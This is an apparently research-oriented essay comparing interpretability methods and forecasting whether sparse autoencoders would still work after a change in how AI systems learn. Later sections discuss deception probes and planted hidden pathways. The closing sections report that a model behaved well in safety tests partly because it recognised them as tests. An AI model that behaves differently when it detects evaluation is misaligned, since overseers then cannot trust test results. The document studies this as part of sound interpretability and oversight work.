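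In the forum discussion mentioned earlier, another participant thought it "extremely obvious" that paradigm shifts would invalidate much AI safety work before superintelligence arrived. This participant asked whether vastly more capable systems would still run neural networks, and whether all their internal calculations would be differentiable. The prediction may be right, but an ordinary sparse autoencoder needs no gradients from the system under study, so differentiability is the wrong thing to ask about for that tool. The other participant doubted that such a shift would come before AI systems had taken over the research.

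### Multiplying the chances

A better forecast estimates the missing steps instead of assuming them. Let $A$ mean that researchers get suitable activations from the new system, $C$ that its features are sparse, linear and few at a time, and $R$ that the autoencoder recovers those features. The chance that all three happen is

$$\Pr(A) \times \Pr(C \mid A) \times \Pr(R \mid A, C).$$

With the invented values 0.95, 0.4 and 0.7, this comes to about 0.27. The two mistakes amount to filling in some of the numbers without looking:

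| Reasoning | Access | Conditions hold | Recovery | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It will run, so it will work" | 0.95 | 1 | 1 | 0.95 |
| "It grew up on backpropagation, so it will fail" | 0.95 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 |
| An estimate for each step | 0.95 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.27 |

The result of 0.27 is too sensitive to its inputs to be taken as a real estimate. Putting the chance that the conditions hold anywhere between 0.2 and 0.7 gives a result between 0.13 and 0.47. The calculation is still useful because it shows which uncertainty matters most. Making access certain would raise the result only to 0.28, whereas raising the chance that the conditions hold from 0.4 to 0.8 would double it.

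The second and third chances have to be conditional. Suppose systems without suitable activations never meet the conditions. The overall chance that the conditions hold is then 0.38. Multiplying 0.95 by 0.38 and 0.7 gives 0.25, but this counts the problem of access twice, because the 0.38 already accounts for it.

The product also ignores that an autoencoder could give correct results even when the conditions fail. The known conditions are sufficient in certain idealised settings, but nobody has shown that they are all necessary. If the autoencoder had a 10% chance of success when they fail, the total probability would rise from 0.27 to 0.32.

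Different evidence is relevant to each factor. Access depends mostly on engineering and company policy. Once a new system exists, people who work with it could settle the question quickly. Before then, a forecaster has to rely on arguments like the one from the human brain.

It is much harder to judge whether the conditions would hold, since evidence on other learning rules is thin and mostly indirect. An experiment that takes fairly little compute would help. Researchers could generate artificial inputs from known sparse features and train small networks on them, some by backpropagation and some by another rule. Because they would know which features were present in each input, they could check whether adding a feature always shifts the activations in the same direction. They wouldn't need an autoencoder, whose faults could distort the result.

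The best evidence on recovery comes from artificial activations that researchers have built to be sparse and linear. On these, recovery depends heavily on the autoencoder's design and on how common the features are. Autoencoders mostly recover common features, so the forecast also depends on what the forecaster counts as success. Someone who wants a summary of typical activations could reasonably put recovery well above 0.7, while someone looking for rare features should put it well below.

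A forecast for a particular year also needs the chance that a new paradigm has arrived by then. *New Paradigms Won't Save You* estimates this with Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted a given time will probably last about as long again. One way to make the rule exact is to say that if $a$ years have passed since the last big change, the chance of waiting at least $r$ more is

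$$\frac{a}{a + r}.$$

According to the post, nine years have passed since the transformer and sixteen since modern deep learning. By this formula, the chance of a new change as big as the transformer is 25% within three years, 50% within nine and 53% within ten. For a change as big as deep learning, the chance is 25% within about five years, 38% within ten and 50% within sixteen. The 25% and 50% results agree with the post's figures.

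These numbers are very rough, since they depend only on which discoveries we count. The post predicts that new paradigms will come faster, because AI has more researchers than ever and may soon have AI systems helping them. It uses the estimate to argue that AGI may come soon even if it requires a new paradigm. It doesn't discuss interpretability, so it doesn't make the forecasting mistake.

The size of the change matters too. The transformer replaced earlier architectures but kept backpropagation, and for another change of that kind, 0.4 may be too low a chance that the conditions hold. Suppose we reserve 0.4 for a change as big as deep learning. For systems of the present kind, suppose that access is certain, the conditions hold with a chance of 0.8, and recovery given the conditions stays at 0.7, which gives 0.56. The chance that autoencoders work on the leading systems in ten years is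 then

$$0.62 \times 0.56 + 0.38 \times 0.27 \approx 0.45.$$

Most of this total comes from the possibility that no such change has happened.

### Would every good learner find such features?

An optimist could accept all this and still object that 0.4 is far too low. They could argue that the world contains many things but only a few are present at once, so any system that learns to deal with it efficiently will represent those things sparsely. This would hold whether the system learns by backpropagation, evolution or a rule nobody has thought of yet. This argument is the best defence of the optimistic forecast because it gives a reason for the missing step.

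It is related to what Sharkey and colleagues call the universality hypothesis, that different neural networks learn similar features and circuits. They regard this as an open question that comparing model families could help settle. Existing research provides little evidence on it because most of the work is on transformers and rarely distinguishes findings specific to one family from those that hold for all.

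Even if universality is true, two systems can represent the same things in different formats. Suppose a system has to keep track of the day of the week and the month. It could give each day and each month its own direction and add the two together. Or it could number the days from 0 to 6 and the months from 0 to 11, compute

$$n = 7 \times \text{month} + \text{day},$$

and store $n$ in binary. There are 84 combinations, so seven binary digits are enough, whereas a separate coordinate for every day and month would take 19.

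In the binary format, going from Monday to Tuesday in January turns 0000000 into 0000001, which changes one digit. In February, the same step turns 0000111 into 0001000, which changes four. "Tuesday" therefore has no direction of its own, even though the seven digits together specify the day exactly. An autoencoder might well find the individual digits, but none of them stands for a particular day or month.

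Which format is more efficient depends on what is scarce. The binary code saves space, but a later layer has to do more work to extract the day. The code is also fragile, because an error in one digit can change both the day and the month. And a learner that improves in small steps might have trouble finding such a code. These are good reasons to expect real systems to use directions, but they concern how the system reads its activations, how noisy it is and how it learns, which an argument based only on the world and efficiency leaves out.

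There is also evidence that learners can do a task equally well but represent it differently. Kumar and colleagues' two skull networks drew the same picture with very different internal patterns. The networks weren't under much pressure to be efficient, though, so a defender could reasonably call them a poor test.

We can estimate how much the defence would change the forecast. Suppose a new system has a 0.8 chance of having sparse, linear features if such features come mainly from the data and the task, and a 0.1 chance otherwise. A forecaster who thinks the first explanation is 43% likely gets the earlier figure of 0.4. At 80%, that figure becomes 0.66, and the whole product rises from 0.27 to 0.44. At 100%, the product is 0.53. So even a firm believer in convergence has no basis for 0.95, because the autoencoder can still fail to recover features that are there.

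### Adapting the tool

Another defence is that researchers would adapt today's autoencoders to a new kind of system. They have already replaced ReLU with TopK and designed encoders for features that a flat boundary can't separate.

This is true, and it adds a second route to success. Suppose that if the original tool fails, researchers have a 50% chance of noticing and, if they notice, a 40% chance of fixing it in time to be useful. The total rises from 0.27 to about 0.41. The calculation includes the chance of noticing because an autoencoder can fail while its latents still look readable, so researchers may not know it needs repair.

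There may also be little time to adapt interpretability tools to a new architecture. The transformer dates from 2017, but Cunningham's and Bricken's groups did not publish their work on sparse autoencoders for language models until 2023. Few people were working on the problem for most of those six years, so another adaptation could go much faster. Mamba is a more encouraging case. In 2024, Ali and colleagues showed that its calculations are mathematically equivalent to a hidden form of attention, the transformer's mechanism for combining information from different tokens. They still had to alter the tools made for transformers before they could use this equivalence.

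*New Paradigms Won't Save You* gives a reason to expect less time in future. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, mostly because companies had to scale up their computing power. They now have that power, so they could train a very large model of a new kind soon after its invention. But the post also predicts that, if progress stalls, companies will turn to existing proposals. Interpretability researchers could build small versions of the published ones now and test whether autoencoders work on them, well before anyone scales them up.

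Developers could also adapt the system to the tool. One participant in the forum discussion suggested that they could keep building AI with deep learning so that current tools would still apply, even if another approach were more competitive. The other thought this very unlikely. Whether developers did so would depend largely on the size of the competitive disadvantage and on whether a regulator required the tools.

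### What else the work provides

The last defence changes the conclusion, because work on sparse autoencoders also produces trained researchers, software for recording and storing activations, and tests that expose a misleading dictionary. Much of this would be useful on a new kind of system even if the autoencoders failed there. For example, the comparison with random networks could detect a bad replacement for the autoencoder as easily as a bad autoencoder.

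If we count these benefits, the fourth line of the original argument could be true even if the tool doesn't work on the successor. Suppose 60% of the work's value depends on the tool itself and 40% is in skills and infrastructure, and that four fifths of that 40% would survive a change of paradigm. The expected share of the value that survives is then $0.6 \times 0.27 + 0.4 \times 0.8$, or about 0.48, and two thirds of that comes from skills and infrastructure.

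But this defence no longer depends on how little input a sparse autoencoder needs. Work on most other interpretability methods also trains people and produces software, so these benefits are a reason to fund interpretability in general. A funder choosing between sparse autoencoders and another method should count only the benefits that differ between them, including each method's chance of working on whatever comes next.

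## Comparing interpretability methods by what they assume

Sparse autoencoders and other interpretability methods differ a good deal in the input they need and in what must be true for them to work, so anyone choosing between them needs to know both. The methods that need the most input don't always assume the most.

### How the other methods work

A linear probe is the simplest alternative. Researchers collect activations from texts with and without some property, such as being deceptive, and fit a weighted sum and a threshold that separate the two groups. The property doesn't have to be sparse, but the probe's training texts must resemble the texts it will be used on. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, reports that deception probes scored above 0.96 on clean benchmarks, where guessing would score 0.5, but were fragile when the texts changed. Training on more varied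 styles raised the average score on unseen styles to about 0.98, so the activations did encode deception linearly, and the original training texts had been too narrow. The choice of layer also matters. According to *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025), the truth of the surrounding text becomes linearly readable in Pythia-6.9B gradually, over many layers.

A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts the output of part of a network from that part's input instead of rebuilding a single set of activations. *Circuit Tracing* replaces a language model's multi-layer perceptrons, the blocks that process each token separately, with transcoders. It then traces how the latents influence one another and the output on a particular prompt, and draws the result as an attribution graph. In *CLT-Forge* (2026), transcoders explained about 70 to 80% of the variance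 on GPT-2 and a small Llama model. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues object in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) that a transcoder is wider than the layer it replaces and can compute things the layer cannot, so it could produce the same output through a different computation.

Activation patching copies activations from one run of a network into another. If copying them from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower into one about the Colosseum changes the answer from Rome to Paris, the copied activations carry information about which building the prompt describes. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) points out that patching assumes the altered activations resemble ones the network produces naturally. Suppose natural activations fill a disc of radius one around the origin. Taking the first coordinate from the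 point $(1, 0)$ and the second from $(0, 1)$ gives $(1, 1)$, which is outside the disc. This is harmless if the difference doesn't affect later layers, but it might activate parts of the network that ordinary inputs never activate.

Patching needs a separate run for every place tested. Gradient-based attribution estimates all the results at once, from two forward passes and one backward pass, according to *RelP* (2025). If $M$ measures the output, the estimated effect of changing activations $a$ to $a'$ is

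$$M(a') - M(a) \approx (a' - a) \cdot \nabla M(a).$$

Attribution patching works if the output changes roughly linearly between the two states. For example, suppose $M(a) = 1/(1 + e^{-a})$ and we change $a$ from 10 to −10. The output falls by almost 1, but the curve is so flat at 10 that multiplying its gradient there by the change in $a$ predicts a fall of 0.0009. *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes averaging the gradient over several points between the two inputs as a remedy. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) notes that the softmax, the step by which attention divides its weight among tokens, is another source of bias.

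Parameter decomposition looks for parts in a network's weights. Bushnaq's group split the weight matrices of a four-layer language model into sums of very simple matrices:

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^\top$$

Each part reads the activations along one direction, $v_c$, and writes along another, $u_c$. A second network estimates how necessary each part is for a given input, as a number $g_c$ between 0 and 1. Training aims to keep the output the same when each part is multiplied by a number between $g_c$ and 1, chosen either at random or to change the output as much as possible. It should then be possible to remove any combination of unnecessary parts without changing the output. Without this requirement, the method could produce a separate set of weights for every training example, which would reproduce the outputs without explaining how the original network computes them.

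Decomposing a network's weights works only if each input uses just a few simple parts of them. The small model used about 205 of roughly 10,000 parts per token, but training rewards using few parts, so this number alone doesn't show that the network is built that way. A longer search for damaging combinations of supposedly unnecessary parts found some that drastically changed the output, so the decomposition was also incomplete.

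Other methods train a language model to describe activations in words. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned copies of the models under study on about a million examples with known answers, to make them answer questions about activations. They tested these oracles on models that had learned to hint at a secret word without saying it. An oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looked inside the model.

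An oracle works only if what it learned from questions with known answers carries over to questions whose answers nobody knows. Barez and colleagues list this as a technical challenge. Oracles often guess wrongly without expressing doubt. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli (2026) found that asking them for a numerical confidence was useless, but agreement among twenty sampled answers was informative. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) adds that activations can contain a concept the oracle fails to put into words.

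*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that doesn't need known answers. One language model describes an activation vector, another rebuilds the vector from the description, and the two train together. As with sparse autoencoders, good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a correct result, because the two models could in principle learn to encode the vector in text whose ordinary meaning doesn't describe it.

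### The methods side by side

| Method | What it reads | What must be true for it to succeed | Change of learning paradigm that would threaten it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probes | Activations and labelled examples | A linear threshold separates the cases, on new inputs too | Systems that store information in compact codes or in the timing of signals |
| Sparse autoencoders | A large sample of activations | Features are sparse, linear and few at a time relative to the width | A learning rule or objective that makes most features active on most inputs |
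| Transcoders and attribution graphs | Activations before and after each replaced part, and the network's connections | The same as for sparse autoencoders, and a few simple latents can imitate each replaced computation | The same as for sparse autoencoders, or systems without stable layers to replace |
| Activation patching | Pairs of inputs, and runs with altered activations | The altered states are realistic, and the rest of the network doesn't compensate | Systems that nobody can pause and alter, or that have many backup mechanisms |
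| Gradient-based attribution | Activations and gradients | The output changes roughly linearly between the two states | Units that switch on and off abruptly, such as spiking units |
| Parameter decomposition | Weights, sample inputs, and runs with altered weights | Each input uses a few simple parts of the weights | Systems that use most of their weights on every input, or keep changing them |
| Descriptions in words | Activations, a language model to read them and, for oracles, questions with known answers | The descriptions stay accurate beyond the training examples | Systems that don't use language or whose concepts have no names |

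The entry for parameter decomposition doesn't mention gradient descent because evolution and local learning rules also store what a network learns in its weights. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) does use gradient descent to justify the method, arguing that if gradient descent puts mechanisms in the weights, the weights are a natural place to look for them. The method would have more trouble with a system that stored much of what it learned elsewhere, such as in a memory that changes while it runs.

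### More input, fewer assumptions

To use activation patching, researchers must be able to overwrite a system's activations and run it again, which outsiders can seldom do. But the method assumes little about how the system arranges its features. In the binary code for dates from the previous section, which stores $7 \times \text{month} + \text{day}$ in seven digits, "Tuesday" has no direction, so no latent can match it. But if researchers copy all seven digits from a run about a Tuesday in February (0001000) into one about a Monday in February (0000111), the system will behave as if the day were Tuesday. They learn that this layer carries the date without needing to understand the code.

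Patching reveals less than a successful autoencoder would, and patching smaller pieces requires more assumptions. Copying only the last digit gives 0000110, the code for a Sunday in January. But copying the first digit from a Monday in December (1001101) into a Sunday in June (0101001) gives 1101001, or 105, which is not the code for any date. This second result is the kind of unrealistic state that Grant and colleagues warn about.

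Parameter decomposition needs a network's weights and many runs with altered versions of them, but it doesn't assume that every feature has a single direction. Such methods have found mechanisms that work in several dimensions in toy networks whose mechanisms were already known. LIME and SHAP need only a system's inputs and outputs, but their explanations can be wrong when the inputs are correlated.

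A demanding input requirement also has the advantage that researchers notice when they can't meet it. They find out on the first attempt if they can't overwrite a system's activations, whereas a sparse autoencoder can fail without their noticing.

### Methods that fail together

People who try several methods usually hope that at least one will work, but this is less likely when the methods share an assumption. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two methods each have a 40% chance of working on a new kind of system. If the chances are independent, at least one works 64% of the time. But suppose both need linear features, the system has a 50% chance of having them, and each method then independently works 80% of the time. Each still has a 40% chance, but the chance that at least one works is only 48%. Someone who already has one of these methods would do better to add an unrelated method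 with a 20% chance of working, which would raise the chance that at least one works to 52%.

Several pairs of methods in the table share a condition. Probes and sparse autoencoders both need information to lie along directions, although only probes need labels. Transcoders share nearly all of the autoencoders' conditions, so adding them gives little protection if those conditions fail. Parameter decomposition is a better complement because it analyzes weights instead of activations and assumes less about features. But like sparse autoencoders, it assumes that only a small part of the system matters on any one input, so both methods would fail on a network where every input used most of the features and most of the weights.

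Researchers also use interventions to check the results of other methods. According to Grant and colleagues, researchers often treat interventions as the final test of whether an autoencoder's features are meaningful. So if interventions mislead on a new system, researchers could accept meaningless features as well as draw wrong conclusions from patching.

Different methods can also appear to work for the same wrong reason, which is that they pick up the input text. An oracle may reconstruct the text from the activations and answer from that (text inversion), and an autoencoder trained on a random network can find features of the text. If both indicate that a model represents Korean, this may only confirm that the prompt was in Korean. Karvonen and colleagues tested for text inversion with models fine-tuned on facts about 100 fictional people. The prompt contained only a person's name, and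 the oracle had to give a fact such as the person's favourite food. For the open models, accuracy was about 14%, compared with 5% without oracle training. The oracles therefore recovered some information that was not in the prompt, although not very reliably.

### Checking a new kind of system

Suppose researchers build a language model with a new learning rule and find readable latents in it. They should repeat the analysis on a randomised model with the same architecture and inputs but no learning. If the randomised model scores just as well, as randomised transformers often did, the scores aren't evidence of learned features. If the real model scores much better, the text and architecture alone can't explain its results, but the latents might still be mixtures of learned features, or match features that the model doesn't use. Researchers also have to randomise everything that learning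 shaped. If evolution chose a network's wiring as well as its weights, randomising only the weights would leave part of the learned structure in place.

Researchers can then generate artificial activations from features they have chosen, matching the real activations in width, averages and covariances. They should try several numbers of simultaneously active features, because nobody knows the real number. If the autoencoder misses most of the planted features, its good scores on the real system don't show that it has found the features there. If it finds them, this rules out a basic inability to handle data with those statistics, but it doesn't show that the real features are sparse and linear, because the artificial ones were designed to be. A second artificial set with the same covariances but no sparse features would help with that question. If the real activations are no easier to rebuild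 from a few latents than this set, there is little sign of sparse structure.

Researchers can also plant facts in the real system, as Karvonen's group did with fictional people. This tests the tool on the system's own activations, but the system may represent planted facts differently from those it learned in its original training.

Another check is to train autoencoders of several sizes on several datasets and see which latents reappear. This can rule out latents that are accidents of a single training run, dictionary size or dataset, but not errors common to every run, such as merging two features that always occur together. It also doesn't show that the system uses the latents that reappear. A latent that doesn't reappear may still match a rare feature that some of the autoencoders missed.

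The last check is to predict how changing particular latents will affect the system's behaviour, then change them and see. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes a useful control, which is to make the same kind of change to randomly chosen latents, with the same number from each layer. If only the original latents have the predicted effect, this shows that the effect doesn't come from just any disturbance of that size, but not that the system normally produces the behaviour through those latents.

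Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested this last limitation by adding hidden pathways to four language models. The pathways were inactive on every ordinary test prompt, so they didn't change the models' normal behaviour. Liu and Chen switched them off to find out which successful interventions had depended on them. One type of intervention searches for a direction that produces the desired answer. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", when the hidden pathways were of a kind that pushed individual neurons outside their normal range, 81 to 100% of this intervention's successes relied mainly on those pathways. Measuring how far the altered activations were from natural ones didn't reliably identify these cases.

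Such pathways may be rare in ordinary models. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, however, about 30% of successful interventions on one grammar task depended on such neurons, in a search that excluded the most likely directions. The test is also poor at detecting pathways in which each neuron stays within its normal range and only the combination is unusual.

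A failed prediction is ambiguous too, because other parts of a network may compensate for the change. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore recommends looking for a pattern of results. Restoring a state should bring the behaviour back, removing it should destroy the behaviour, a simpler circuit should be able to replace it, and the effects should carry over to new examples.

### Where researchers have moved their effort

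Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and then made them a lower priority. Its *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains that the team is now less interested in fully reverse-engineering networks and prefers projects with a measurable test of usefulness. The autoencoders ran without trouble on the largest models, so the input requirements were not the problem. But in the first six months after Bricken's study, the team learned little about whether the autoencoders could provide an interpretable description of any activation.

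Two of the team's complaints concern what must be true for the method to work. Autoencoders leave a reconstruction error that shows no sign of disappearing, and networks compensate for interventions, which makes the results hard to interpret. Another complaint is that the method didn't help enough. The team expected probes built on latents to outperform ordinary probes on unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't. The team also cites Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which behaved well in safety tests partly because it recognised them as tests. Anthropic's researchers reduced this recognition by subtracting a direction derived from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and the measured rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this direction.

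Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, defend autoencoders as a way to find new concepts. They accept that simpler methods do better when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or edit. They cite a comparison across 113 classification tasks in which classifiers that used latents did no better than classifiers that used the raw activations. But a probe needs labelled examples of a concept, while an autoencoder can work without them and suggest concepts that nobody had thought of, such as which themes in news headlines attract readers.

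Less also has to be true for an autoencoder to be useful for generating hypotheses about data. If an autoencoder suggests that headlines about protests get more clicks, researchers can test the idea on new headlines, whether or not the language model uses "protest" as a feature. They could even keep using an old model for this after AI systems had started to learn in another way. But researchers who want to discover unknown concepts in a new system still need the latents to match that system's features. Google DeepMind's team agrees that autoencoders are good for discovery and objects mainly to how much effort the field has put into them.

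Bushnaq and colleagues base their case for parameter decomposition mostly on what must be true for it to work. They argue that it makes fewer assumptions about a network's representations than transcoders do, and that its parts are less likely to split as the decomposition grows. They also say that researchers can readily apply it to any architecture, but that claim is about running the method rather than whether it works. The evidence so far comes from a model with 67 million parameters. Parameter decomposition gave better predictions than transcoders for the same number of active parts when each was trained in its usual way, but not when both had the same training objective. Bushnaq's group also edited one part to make the model complete every emoticon as a surprised face, but conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples did this with fewer side effects.

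Describing activations in words appeals to researchers more for its convenience. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that earlier tools taught researchers a great deal but that their outputs have to be interpreted. A skilled reader is therefore one of the inputs a sparse autoencoder needs, whereas a written description takes much less skill to read. The drawback, which Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge, is that an oracle gives an answer without revealing the mechanism behind it.

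None of these groups says it moved mainly because the way AI systems learn might change. Google DeepMind's team wants its work to be useful within about ten years and particularly values results within two to five, so such a change would matter little to its plans if it were distant. Its advice to try simple methods such as prompting first might still help with a new kind of system, because prompting assumes nothing about how the system represents features. But as the tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed, a system may behave differently when it recognises that someone is testing it.
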